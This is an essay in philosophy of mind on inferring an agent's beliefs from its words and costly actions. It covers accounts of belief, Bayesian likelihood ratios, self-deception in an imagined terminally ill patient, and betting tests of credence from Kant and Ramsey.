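# Inferring What an Agent Believes from What It Does and What It Says

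## Belief, assertion and conduct: what an observer has to go on

People explain and predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs, and their main evidence for those beliefs is what a person says and does. Speech and conduct usually agree, but Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017) describes a case in which they do not. Nancy sincerely says that her underachieving adult son will soon be one of the top salespeople in his company, but much of her other behaviour looks more pessimistic. Suppose, for example, that she sets money aside to cover his rent and talks him out of a more expensive flat. An observer who wants to know what she believes about his prospects has to decide how much weight to give her statement and how much to give her actions.

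There is good reason to give conduct more weight than words when the agent risks something by acting. The common argument is that talk carries no risk, while someone who really believes a claim will stake something on it. This argument depends on facts about the agent that an observer can easily get wrong.

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than ordinary speakers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case or regard it as true. Belief in this sense requires no reflection and implies no doubt. Most adults, for example, believe that they have heads, though they rarely think about it. Belief also comes in degrees. A person's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true).

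An assertion is a statement that a speaker puts forward as true, sincerely or not. An avowal is a sincere statement of what the speaker takes themselves to believe. A lie is therefore an assertion but not an avowal. An avowal can still be wrong if the speaker has misjudged their own state of mind. A disposition is a standing tendency to act or speak in a certain way in given circumstances. It can exist without being displayed, just as salt is soluble even when dry. Costly conduct is non-verbal action by which an agent gives up or risks something it values. The cost depends on the agent, so a sum that is a sacrifice for a student may be trivial to a banker.

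### Three accounts of what belief is

On one account, to believe a claim is to judge on reflection that it is true. Schwitzgebel, who rejects this view, calls it intellectualism and defines it as the claim that such intellectual endorsement is sufficient, or nearly sufficient, for belief. Saul Kripke's "disquotational principle" is similar: if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, then the speaker believes what the sentence expresses. L. Jonathan Cohen went further and defined belief as a tendency to feel that something is true when one considers the matter, whether or not one is willing to act on it. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, places older views in the same family, including David Hume's view that belief is a particular vividness of an idea in the mind and Cardinal Newman's view that it is a mental assent. On this account, Nancy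 believes that her son will succeed, and something else, such as anxiety or long habit, must explain the rent money.

A rival account identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions. Older versions dealt mainly with outward behaviour: the believer tends to agree when someone states the claim, to show surprise if it turns out false, and to rely on it in making plans. Later versions add tendencies that nobody else can see, such as feeling confident or silently drawing conclusions. These help with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. His private disapproval is as much a part of the pattern as the protest he would make in a safer country. Nancy has only part of the pattern that goes with confidence in her son. Schwitzgebel would place her between believing and not believing, though he admits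 that some stricter philosophers would say she doesn't have the belief at all.

According to the third account, representationalism, a belief is something stored in the mind. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and stores a representation of that fact in memory. Days later, during a video about molluscs, the representation comes back and causes Kai to mention the fact. Jerry Fodor and others think of these representations as sentences in an inner "language of thought". To count as a belief, a stored representation must also be available for reasoning and for working out how to get what one wants. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this picture, according to the encyclopedia. It leaves Nancy's case open, because a mind that stores separate sentences can store two that conflict, and she might draw on one when she talks about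 her son and on the other when she plans her spending.

So the three accounts disagree about what the observer is trying to find out. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, holds that conflicts like Nancy's force a choice, since only one of belief's connections, to speech or to action, can be part of what belief is. But an observer can look at the evidence without first settling that dispute. In ordinary cases a believer endorses the claim, acts on it and has it stored, and each account gives the observer some reason to attend to both speech and action.

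### Bain and the readiness to act

The classic argument for inferring belief from conduct comes from the Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain, in *The Emotions and the Will*, first published in 1859. Bain wrote that "belief has no meaning, except in reference to our actions". A thirsty animal with water at its lips drinks because drinking relieves the thirst at once, so Bain sees no need to explain the drinking by belief. An animal that runs towards a distant brook gets no relief from running. Bain holds that belief keeps it going, because the animal relies on a connection between the glistening surface it sees and the relief to come. Belief therefore shows in actions that are worth doing only as a means to something else. Bain also uses these actions to measure how strong a belief is. The closer the animal's energy in running comes to its energy in drinking, the firmer its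 belief.

By the same reasoning, a sacrifice should be informative. The agent would not accept the loss for its own sake, so it must be acting on some expectation, though this reasoning does not establish which one.

One difficulty is that people believe many things they never act on. Bain replies that readiness to act is enough. Someone who believes that the Earth is twenty-five thousand miles round may never use the figure, but would commit to it if appointed to sail round the globe. If they would hesitate, the belief was hollow, however often they had repeated the number. No one can travel round Sirius, so Bain says that a person believes the star's circumference is a little over three times its diameter if they act on the same geometry at home. This stretches the test considerably, because an observer who has watched someone measure wheels has learned about that person's trust in geometry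 but very little about their opinion of Sirius.

Bain dismissed as "pseudo-convictions" the claims about science and history that people repeat from the better informed without disputing them or ever risking anything on them. He thought a terrible threat might make him affirm, once, that three times four is six, but he could not use that arithmetic in his bargains. He also thought people will accept all sorts of inconsistencies on matters that are never tested in practice.

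Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, took from these discussions a short definition of belief, "that upon which a man is prepared to act", and said that pragmatism was scarcely more than a corollary of it. Engel stresses that Peirce meant possible as well as actual behaviour, so an observer can count someone's failure to act on a claim as evidence against belief only if the occasion called for action.

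Bain and John Stuart Mill both added notes to James Mill's chapter *Belief*. The younger Mill agreed with Bain that a believer is prepared to rely on a claim in action and take the consequences, but he did not accept this as a definition of belief. He objected that Bain had distinguished believing from merely thinking of two things together only by what follows from each. If one state of mind leads to action and the other stops at thought, the states themselves must already differ. The objection seems right, but it leaves Bain's test largely unharmed, since readiness to act can be a good sign of belief whatever belief turns out to be. In his own note, Bain warned of a more practical problem, which is that natural energy can make a belief look stronger or weaker than it is. A vigorous person will keep up a fast pace towards a doubtful goal, while a feeble one will dawdle however good the evidence.

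### What words and actions can each show

Speakers usually know their own minds, so an observer can use what they say as evidence of what they believe, alongside Bain's test. Philosophers call this self-knowledge first-person authority, and they explain it in different ways. On Alex Byrne's explanation, a person who wants to know whether they believe that it is raining looks out of the window, not inward. They reach a conclusion about the weather and then attribute that conclusion to themselves. Anyone who follows this procedure ends up with a true report, because reaching the conclusion is already a way of coming to believe it. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a more mechanical explanation, in which the mind detects a stored representation and puts "I believe that" in front of it. Sydney Shoemaker argues that the belief that one believes something contains the original belief as a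 part, so a person who believes that they believe something must also believe it.

Schwitzgebel, who surveys these proposals, points out that they fit best with the endorsement account. If believing also includes how one acts and reacts in general, then knowing what one believes is much harder, since few people keep accurate track of their own reactions. Nancy knows better than anyone what she judges when she thinks about her son's career, but her sister might be better at predicting how Nancy would react to news of his promotion.

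Speech can also be more precise than conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Heddy, who boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. An observer can reasonably infer that she believes a hurricane may be coming. But the same conduct would fit the belief that a hurricane is certain, or that one is unlikely but would be ruinous, or that her insurer will refuse to pay if she leaves the windows bare. Heddy could say in one sentence which of these she believes. Speech can also reveal beliefs that a person has no occasion or ability to act on. The encyclopedia mentions a recently paralysed person, who can no longer act on beliefs by moving as before, and an American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice. Asking the homebody is almost the only way to find out that he or she believes this.

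Action never comes from belief alone. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe it will keep them dry and want to stay dry. Someone who expects rain but enjoys getting wet will leave it at home. Roderick Chisholm raised this point against philosophers who hoped to define each belief by the behaviour it produces, and it is also a problem for an observer who infers beliefs from behaviour. A person who leaves without an umbrella may expect a dry day, like rain, or think umbrellas are useless. An observer can usually make the same act fit a different belief by assuming a different desire.

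When the stakes are high, people may act as if they doubt something they believe. Michael Bratman describes someone about to climb a ladder who believes that it is stable but checks it anyway, because a fall would be so serious. Conversely, a scientist may base years of research on a theory without thinking it literally true. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, which means using a claim as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. An observer who inferred belief from the scientist's years of work would be wrong.

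Assertion is an act and, like other acts, reflects what the speaker wants. People say things to inform, but also to please, to fit in, or to end a conversation. Speaking can also be risky, as the Muscovite knew. An observer needs a way to judge how much a given act, spoken or not, should change their opinion about what the agent believes.

### How much a piece of behaviour should count

Probability theory supplies one. Start with the observer's credence that the agent believes the claim, and express it as odds: the probability that the agent believes it, divided by the probability that the agent does not. A credence of 0.5 gives even odds, or 1; a credence of 0.75 gives odds of 3. The likelihood ratio of a piece of behaviour is the probability of that behaviour if the agent believes the claim, divided by its probability if the agent does not. Bayes' theorem then gives the rule:

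posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observer sees the behaviour, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

Bain gave the example of a capitalist, who shows trust in a project by putting money into it. Suppose an observer wonders whether an acquaintance believes that a friend's new company will succeed, and starts from even odds. In this invented example, 90% of those who believe in the company would say so if the founder asked, as would 60% of those who don't, out of politeness. The likelihood ratio of the assertion is 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, which raises the observer's credence from 50% to 60%. Equivalently, among 100 believers and 100 non-believers, 150 people would praise the company, and 90 of them would believe in it.

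Now suppose that the acquaintance puts a large part of their savings into the company. If 30% of believers would do this but only 2% of non-believers would, the ratio is 15, and the observer's credence rises to about 94%. Investing is stronger evidence of belief than praise because, although believers are less likely to invest than to offer praise, non-believers hardly ever invest.

The observer's initial credence still matters. If it had been only 10%, the same investment would have raised it to 62.5%, which is far from proof.

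| Behaviour | Believers | Non-believers | Likelihood ratio | Credence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the company | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Does not praise it | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Invests savings | 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% |
| Does not invest | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 42% |
| Invests, when non-believers also gain by it | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 55% |

Failing to invest is only weak evidence against belief, even though investing is strong evidence for it. Most believers do not invest either, because they have no money to spare, dislike risk or have more urgent expenses. The likelihood ratio for not investing is 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, so the observer's credence drops only from 50% to about 42%. Withholding praise is much stronger evidence against belief. Almost all believers would have offered it, so silence has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers the credence from 50% to 20%. "If you really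 believed it, you would have paid for it" is therefore a weak argument in most cases, and often a weaker one than "you would at least have said so."

An acquaintance might praise the company but keep their savings in the bank. The observer can multiply the two ratios if, among believers and among non-believers alike, people who praise the company are just as likely to invest as those who don't. The product of 1.5 and 0.71 is about 1.07, so the two observations together barely change the observer's estimate. The condition is demanding, however. An acquaintance who wants the founder's favour has a motive both to praise and to invest, and then the second behaviour adds less to the first than multiplication would suggest.

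That motive illustrates the other mistake. Suppose the founder gives contracts to shareholders, and 25% of non-believers now invest to get them, while 30% of believers still invest. The money at risk is the same as before, but the likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 1.2, so the investment is weaker evidence than the polite remark.

The sacrifice an act requires matters, then, only through these two probabilities. It normally helps the observer because people who don't believe a claim have little reason to make sacrifices to act on it, so requiring a larger sacrifice deters a larger share of non-believers than of believers. If it deters the same share of both groups, the act is no stronger as evidence. Suppose the founder lives at the top of a steep hill, and the climb deters half of the believers and half of the non-believers who would have praised the company to the founder's face. The figures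 are now 45% and 30%, and the ratio is still 1.5.

An observer's account of belief determines whom they count as a believer. If sincere endorsement is enough, believers include people like Nancy, whose conduct lags behind her judgment, and a smaller proportion of believers will invest. If belief is a pattern of dispositions that includes relying on the claim in one's plans, some of those people no longer count, and the proportion who invest is higher. Two observers who agree on every fact about the acquaintance can therefore assign different likelihood ratios to the same purchase of shares. Whichever account an observer adopts, the hardest number to estimate is usually the probability that a non-believer would do the same thing, because the observer has to know what else a person who thinks the claim is false could gain from it.

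## The terminally ill patient who says she will recover

The philosopher Amélie Rorty invented a cancer specialist, Dr. Androvna, who denies that she has cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters hinting at her departure. *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* (Porcher 2014) describes a similar oncologist who ignores unmistakable symptoms and deflects the family's attempts to discuss them. Suppose Androvna has now been diagnosed with incurable cancer and tells everyone she will recover. She has paid a lawyer and spent long evenings on the letters, but telling people she will recover took no money and little effort. An observer who trusts actions that take money or effort over words will conclude that she believes she is dying.

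That may be right, but her statement seems sincere, and some of her actions fit it. If she has also booked a holiday for next summer and paid the deposit, the observer has to explain the booking as well as the will.

### The puzzle of self-deception

Self-deception, the natural description of Androvna's case, looks impossible if taken literally. One person deceives another by getting them to believe something the deceiver knows is false. To do this to herself, Androvna must believe that she is dying, or she would have nothing to hide, and she must also believe that she is not, or the deception has failed. Philosophers call this the static paradox. The dynamic paradox is about how she could get into such a state. She would have to carry out a plan to mislead herself without noticing the plan, since a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

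Donald Davidson accepted that she has both beliefs and proposed that a boundary in the mind keeps them apart. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that the puzzle arises only from treating self-deception as if it were one person deceiving another. Most philosophers since Davidson have given up the literal reading, but they disagree about which of the two beliefs to drop.

### Gendler's theory of pretense

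*Self-Deception as Pretense* (Gendler 2007) explains the patient's behavior without attributing to her a belief that she will recover. In paradigm cases, the self-deceived person makes believe that the welcome claim is true, often while believing that it is false and not believing that it is true. Unlike an ordinary daydream, this make-believe plays most of belief's normal role. It is vivid to the person when she considers her own mind, and it motivates her actions in a wide range of circumstances. On this account, Androvna imagines getting well, feels much as she would if she expected to, and books the holiday.

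Gendler also explains how someone might get into this condition. The patient starts with a fantasy of being well, which is not yet self-deception. Thinking about the illness distresses her, so she turns away from reminders of it and towards anything that suits the fantasy. She may act confident around other people and gradually start doing so when she is alone. She never decides to deceive herself, so she has no plan to hide from herself. She doesn't hold contradictory beliefs either, because her only belief about her prognosis is that she is dying.

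Why not call the make-believe a belief, if it does so much of the same work? Gendler relies here on David Velleman, who argued that imagination can move people to act much as belief does. A child who imagines being an elephant waves an arm like a trunk. In an example that Velleman adapts from Hume, a person hanging at a great height in a secure cage clings to the bars while knowing that this adds nothing to their safety. Velleman concluded that belief's effect on action can't be what distinguishes it from imagination. He thought the difference was that a believer accepts a claim with the aim of accepting something true. Porcher reconstructs the argument that Gendler builds on this:

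1. An attitude is a belief if and only if it aims at truth.
2. Self-deception does not aim at truth.
3. So self-deception is not belief.

The second premise is plausible in Androvna's case. She seems to hold on to the idea of recovery because she wants it to be true, whatever her scans show.

Gendler's own example is a man who has a terrible disease but deceives himself by telling himself that he is healthy. His doctors offer him a medicine that greatly benefits people with the disease and causes terrible pain to people without it. Refusing it has the opposite effects. A man who really believed he was healthy might refuse. Gendler thinks the self-deceived man would probably take it, because a forced choice with so much at stake would lead him to act on his underlying belief that he is ill.

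She tests belief by looking at costly actions, but she doesn't count all of them. If pretense can motivate many kinds of action, some will be expensive, like paying the deposit on the holiday. An observer should therefore rely on choices that matter enough to make the patient stop pretending.

### Sincere words and biased beliefs

Robert Audi and Georges Rey also deny that the patient believes she will recover, but they attribute less to her than Gendler does. As Porcher explains their view, self-deception requires only a disposition to affirm the welcome claim sincerely, aloud or in private. Such affirmation is not as deeply connected to other kinds of action as belief is. On their view, the patient still believes that she is dying. This explains the will and the letters well, but it has trouble explaining the holiday, because paying a deposit goes beyond affirming that she will recover.

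Mele holds that the patient does believe she will recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) lists his jointly sufficient conditions for entering self-deception: her belief is false, her evidence better supports the opposite conclusion, her motives bias how she treats that evidence, and this bias causes the belief. Mele later added that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance she is wrong, and that she mistakes her biased thinking for proper critical reasoning. None of these conditions requires her to believe she is dying or to intend to mislead herself.

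The bias may arise partly because some mistakes would hurt the person more than others. In the encyclopedia's example, Josh loves a certain chocolate and hopes that its producer doesn't exploit farmers. Wrongly condemning the chocolate would deprive him of a pleasure that no other brand can replace, while wrongly approving of it would do him little harm, so he demands much more evidence for the bad news than for the good. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, wrongly approving of the chocolate could damage his credibility, and he would be more alert to the bad news even though his hope was the same. Androvna might likewise ask for a third opinion on a bad scan but accept an encouraging blood test at once.

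The obvious objection to Mele is that Androvna made a will. He replies that she can believe she doesn't have cancer and still think there is a significant chance that she does, and that this suspicion is enough to explain her behavior. Some critics think suspicion is too weak to explain more severe conflicts between what people say and what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, rushes away from her teacher and feels dread when an email about her performance arrives. The critics infer that Ellen knows she is doing badly. But she would have the same reason not to open the email if she only thought she was probably doing badly.

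Gendler and Audi face an objection too. Kevin Lynch argues that if the patient privately has the accurate belief and only says or pretends otherwise, she hardly seems deceived. She looks more like someone avoiding an unpleasant subject. How far this counts against Gendler and Audi depends on whether her statement is a mistake about her own mind. A later example, of a child playing a troll, will make that question harder.

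### Which choices would tell the theories apart

The will is worth making even if Androvna thinks she will probably recover. To see how much this matters, let p be her credence that the bad news is true. Suppose that an action leaves her better off by G if the news is true and worse off by C if it is false. On average, she gains by acting if

pG > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(G + C).

The table applies this to five choices, using invented gains and losses.

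| Choice | Gain if the bad news is true | Loss if it is false | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a will | 49 | 1 | 2% |
| Writing farewell letters | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Taking the medicine in Gendler's example | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Spending her retirement savings | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Stopping chemotherapy | 1 | 19 | 95% |

Suppose that Androvna's credence in the bad news is 20% if Mele is right about her and 90% if Gendler is right. In both cases she has good reason to make the will and write the letters, so these acts don't help an observer much in deciding which theory is correct. Her staying in chemotherapy doesn't help much either, though it may be the most demanding thing she does. A patient who is 90% sure that it will fail may still accept it for the remaining 10% chance that it works, so her endurance doesn't prove that she expects to live.

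A choice can separate the two theories only if its threshold is between 20% and 90%. Gendler designed the medicine example well, because taking the medicine and refusing it have mirror-image effects, which keeps the threshold at 50% however great the benefits and the pain are. No real medicine works like this, so the savings are a more realistic test. A woman who expects to die within months has much less use for a pension than one who expects to recover.

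But the observer learns less about what Androvna believes if she leaves her savings alone than if she starts to spend them. She may want her children to inherit the money, in which case she would keep it whatever her prognosis. She may also be pretending that she has a future, and might go on providing for it as part of the pretense. Spending the money would be natural for someone who believed that she was dying, as Gendler and Audi both think Androvna does, and reckless for someone who expected to live to eighty. She could refuse to bet on her own survival simply because she found the offer repellent, so a refusal would not settle what she believes, even though a bet might seem a more direct test.

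Gendler's prediction that pretense gives way when the stakes are high is doubtful. Porcher describes a businessman, already heavily in debt, who overestimates his abilities, ignores his past failures and asks for a large loan. One of his ideas is to sell car batteries in a beach town whose population falls from 30,000 in summer to 3,000 for the rest of the year. Porcher finds it hard to see how the businessman could take such a risk on the basis of make-believe.

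The businessman is an invented character, like the man offered the medicine, so his behaviour can't settle how real people would act. He also already owes more than he can repay, so he has less to lose from another loan than a solvent person would. Still, Porcher is surely right that people sometimes ruin themselves through self-deception. Gendler could answer that those people have ordinary false beliefs and fall outside her paradigm cases. But then a patient who refused the medicine could never count against the theory, because his refusal would only show that he wasn't a paradigm case.

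### Does self-deception aim at truth?

Porcher objects that the argument from truth confuses a belief with the process that produced it. Belief as a kind of attitude may aim at truth even when desire has distorted how a particular belief was formed. Velleman himself allowed that the mechanisms behind a man's thought that he is Napoleon might still be directed at truth but diverted from it, and wrote that the man would then have deceived himself into a false belief.

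Gendler accepts that cognitive biases can produce defective beliefs. Otherwise, it would follow that people who overrate their driving don't really believe they drive well. She thinks self-deception is different because self-deceived people don't readily admit that their attitude is unjustified when someone points it out. Porcher answers that people with a flattering view of their own abilities are also hard to correct, yet nobody doubts that they believe it.

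The argument does fail in the form Porcher gives it, but a defender of Gendler could try a narrower version. Beliefs normally keep responding to evidence after they form. If nothing a doctor tells Androvna ever lowers her confidence, that is a fact about her present attitude as well as its history, and it gives some reason to doubt that the attitude is belief. How unresponsive a belief can be is a hard question, which also comes up with delusions. As Porcher recognises, the pretense theory could be true even if this argument for it is bad.

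### Can someone act on make-believe without knowing it?

A more serious objection concerns how pretense leads to action. In *The Motivational Role of Belief*, Van Leeuwen rejects Velleman's claim that belief and imagination motivate people in the same way. He describes a young man who inherits one of his uncle's two houses, either a beach house or an inland house in a rat-infested area. Whichever he gets, he vividly imagines having inherited the other. He will look for deals on surfboards if he believes he has the beach house, and for an exterminator if he believes he has the inland one. If belief and imagination had all the same effects, he would behave the same way in both situations.

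Imagination does guide action sometimes, and Van Leeuwen uses a childhood memory to explain when. He and his friend Chris were pretending to be heroes in a magical kingdom, with sticks for swords. Chris called out that he was stuck in a muddy field, and Van Leeuwen told him to use his magical powers. Chris said he was really stuck. Van Leeuwen immediately forgot about the monsters, helped him get his boot out, and then went back to the game. His imagination had guided his movements only while he believed they were playing. If he had imagined a monster in church, he would not have stabbed at it.

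On this view belief is the "practical ground" of imagination. Beliefs can guide action in any setting, while imaginings guide it only in certain settings. Beliefs also represent which setting a person is in and inform the choice to act on an imagining. Van Leeuwen uses a regress argument to show that beliefs represent the setting. A person who acts on an imagining only in the right setting must somehow represent that setting. If this representation were another imagining, it too would guide action only in the right setting, and the person would need a further representation to recognise that setting. The regress has to end with an attitude that can guide action in any setting, and he thinks that attitude is belief.

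Porcher applies this to self-deception. To act on her make-believe, Androvna would have to believe that she was making believe. But a patient who believes that she is only pretending to get better has not deceived herself. Porcher concludes that she can act on her self-deception only if she believes that she will recover.

The conclusion follows if the belief about the setting has to be conscious, but Van Leeuwen doesn't require this. He says that people often start acting on an imagining automatically. Androvna might recognise, without putting it into words, that a family dinner is an occasion for talking about next summer and that a meeting with her lawyer is not. This would also explain why she behaves differently in the two settings. But she now needs another hidden belief, about what she is doing, and one attraction of the pretense theory was that it avoided such complications. Van Leeuwen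 is also cautious about psychiatric cases. He interviewed a woman who had suffered from severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and had felt compelled to say prayers in sequences of five to protect her family from car accidents and other disasters, though she said she knew the disasters would not happen.

Some philosophers think that beliefs play an even larger role in pretense. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich hold that imagining never leads directly to action. On their account, it gives the pretender a belief about what would happen if the pretense were true, and the pretender acts on that belief and a wish to behave accordingly. Van Leeuwen replies that he has pretended to shoot a professor over a bad grade without believing that he would do so if he got one. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) argues that all recent theories on which imagination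 motivates action still face the objection that intermediate beliefs motivate it instead.

### The child who plays at being a troll

If the patient is only pretending, it is not obvious why she is irrational. In *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, Doggett makes this point with the example of Bob, a six-year-old obsessed with trolls. Bob talks and acts like a troll all day, and when he considers what to eat, he thinks of rotting flesh. He believes that he is a person, but the pretense is vivid to him and guides a wide range of his actions. He therefore has all the features that Gendler uses to characterise self-deception, but he is neither irrational nor self-deceived.

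Gendler says that irrationality involves something imaginary *inappropriately* playing the role of something real, and Doggett asks what makes this inappropriate for the patient, Androvna, but not for Bob. One answer, which he finds in a footnote of Gendler's, is that self-deceived people are wrong about what they believe. Bob knows that he believes he is a person. Androvna notices how vivid her recovery seems and how much she does because of it, and infers that she believes in it. Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández base their theories on this kind of mistake. In their view, the patient does not believe that she will recover, but she believes that she believes it.

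This would explain how her statement could be sincere and still misreport her mind. It also partly answers Lynch, since the patient is deceived about herself, though not about the cancer. Doggett leaves open whether the mistake is essential to self-deception, and he suggests that alief, an automatic response that Gendler described in later work, might explain the irrationality better than pretense does. But if the mistake is essential, the observer can't ask the patient to find out whether she believes or pretends that she will recover, because she will say she believes it either way.

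### From pretense to belief

Wei (2020), in *The role of pretense in the process of self-deception*, argues that self-deception often starts with pretense but, when it succeeds, always ends in an attitude of the same general kind as belief, one that the evidence doesn't justify. Because pretending usually has limited effects on what people do, Wei distinguishes it from this final attitude. Androvna might begin by acting cheerful for her children's sake and end up convinced that she will recover. Porcher also allows that people may deceive themselves by pretending, though he denies that the result is pretense.

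Wei's proposal seems more plausible than the view that self-deception is only pretense, because it allows for both the patient who would take the medicine and the businessman who asks for the loan, who may be at different stages. It also means that an observer should consider when the agent did or said each thing. If Androvna signed her will in March, that is poor evidence of what she believes in June, even if she said the same thing about her recovery in both months. But the proposal provides no outward sign that the change has happened, and since belief comes in degrees, there may be no definite moment when it does.

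Her confidence might also rise and fall. Chan and Rowbottom, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, give the example of a husband who loses confidence in his wife's fidelity when he finds evidence against it. His despair makes him concentrate on signs of her love, and his confidence rises again, further than the evidence warrants. Androvna could have written her letters after a bad scan and booked the holiday after a good week. Each action would then express what she believed at the time, and she would never have pretended or held two contradictory beliefs at once.

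### What the patient means by "I will recover"

"I know I will live" may express hope, or a resolve to get through treatment, rather than a forecast, much as a footballer who says "we're going to win this" at half-time isn't necessarily estimating the odds. In that case the patient isn't reporting a belief, so writing a will doesn't contradict what she says. If she hopes to live and fears that she won't, she has reason both to book the holiday and to see the lawyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by Sophie Archer, who thinks that attitudes such as hope, suspicion and anxiety can explain the standard cases of self-deception without the person believing either the welcome or the unwelcome claim.

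An observer can sometimes find out what Androvna meant by asking more specific questions. If she accurately reports what her doctors expect, she hasn't misunderstood them. If she then discusses who should look after her children if she dies, her earlier remark was probably an expression of hope. If she says that the doctors have confused her scans with someone else's, she probably meant it as a forecast.

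The ambiguity would also affect a survey. Suppose 100 people with incurable cancer are asked whether chemotherapy may cure them. Forty believe it may, and 36 of these say so. Of the other 60, 24 say the same because they are hopeful or don't want to sound defeated. The survey would find that 60% of patients think a cure is possible, when only 40% do. Some of the 36 who believe what they say may never have received a clear explanation from their doctors. They would be mistaken about their prognosis without having deceived themselves.

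*In Defense of “Denial”* argues that it is hard to tell whether a patient is in denial, self-deceived or unrealistically optimistic, and that clinicians should be more permissive towards such patients. It recommends that they intervene only when a patient significantly misunderstands her situation and so makes decisions that are clearly bad for her, especially by her own values and goals. On this view, a doctor has less reason to argue with Androvna about her prognosis after learning about her will, even if the doctor still can't tell what she believes.

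## The speaker who is asked to bet on a claim

For most claims, a bet is a quick way to find out how confident a speaker is. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A824/B852), Immanuel Kant called betting the usual touchstone for telling firm belief from mere persuasion. He observed that people often state opinions as if they had no fear of being wrong, until someone proposes a bet. The speaker may then turn out to be "persuaded enough for one ducat but not for ten", because at ten he notices that he could be mistaken. He loses his confidence if he imagines staking his whole life's happiness. Kant concluded that this kind of belief has only a degree, which varies with what is at stake.

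On Merle's (2025) reading of the test in *Kant's wager?*, someone who firmly believes a claim will bet on it, so a refusal disproves firm belief, but an acceptance doesn't prove it. With the friend's company, by contrast, buying shares was strong evidence of belief, and not buying them was weak evidence against it. Merle's reading is right only if every firm believer would take the bet. At one ducat (3.5 grams of gold) and good odds, nearly all of them might, and then a refusal is informative. At ten ducats, many people who are just as sure will have some other reason to decline.

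Kant also wrote that he might well bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited, if experience could settle the matter. It couldn't in the 1780s, so he risked no money by saying this. A speaker who says they would make a bet that nobody can settle risks no more than they would by making any other assertion.

### Ramsey and the price of a ticket

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey turned betting from a test of belief into a way to measure it. He thought that people are, in a sense, betting all the time. Anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. He also described a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the way but could walk across the fields to ask someone. The further he would go to ask, the less sure he is. If taking the wrong road would lose him an hour, and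 he would spend at most twelve minutes on asking, his credence that he has the right road is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Money makes the arithmetic simpler. Suppose that a ticket pays $100 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. A speaker with credence c who buys it for x dollars gains 100 − x if the claim is true and loses x if it is false. The expected gain is

c(100 − x) − (1 − c)x = 100c − x.

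Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the claim is true. A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about expected gain, buys it only when it costs less than $100 times the agent's credence in the claim. A speaker who says she is certain should be willing to pay $99. If she refuses the ticket at $80, her credence seems to be no higher than 0.8. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) gives the usual definition, on which a bet is fair for an agent who would willingly take either side of it, and the agent's credence is the fair price divided by the prize.

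Ramsey considered betting a fundamentally sound but inexact way to measure belief. An extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many, and some people enjoy betting while others dislike it. The offer of a bet may also change the opinion it is supposed to measure. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which can disturb the field.

Ramsey replaced money with a scale of value built from the agent's own preferences. He first looked for a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss. If she prefers outcome A to outcome B, but doesn't mind whether she gets A on heads and B on tails or the reverse, she believes in heads to degree one half. An observer can then use the coin to compare differences in value between outcomes. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads,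 C on tails", then A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D. With enough of these comparisons, the observer can measure prizes by their value to her and infer her credences from her bets. By 1929 Ramsey had become more cautious about what such credences are. In a postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he stopped treating them as psychological quantities and instead treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

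### Reasons to refuse a good bet

Risk aversion alone can explain Kant's observation about the ducats. Suppose the speaker owns twelve ducats and is 70% sure of his claim, and that doubling his wealth would please him as much as halving it would hurt him. He should accept an even bet of one ducat, which would leave him with thirteen or eleven. He should refuse an even bet of ten, because winning would bring him to twenty-two ducats, less than double his wealth, while losing would leave him with two, a sixth of it. His confidence is 70% in both cases. He refuses the larger bet because it risks too much of his wealth, so an observer would be wrong to take the refusal as a sign of doubt.

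Smaller stakes reduce this problem, but they also make it cheaper for a speaker to bet on a claim she doubts, for fun or to avoid looking foolish.

Some people refuse to gamble at any price. An observer can check for this by also offering the opposite ticket. Suppose the speaker turns down the $80 ticket, and the observer then offers her a $20 ticket that pays $100 if the claim is false. If she is risk-neutral and her credence in the claim is below 0.8, this ticket is worth more than $20 to her and she should buy it. If she refuses both tickets, low credence can't fully explain her refusals.

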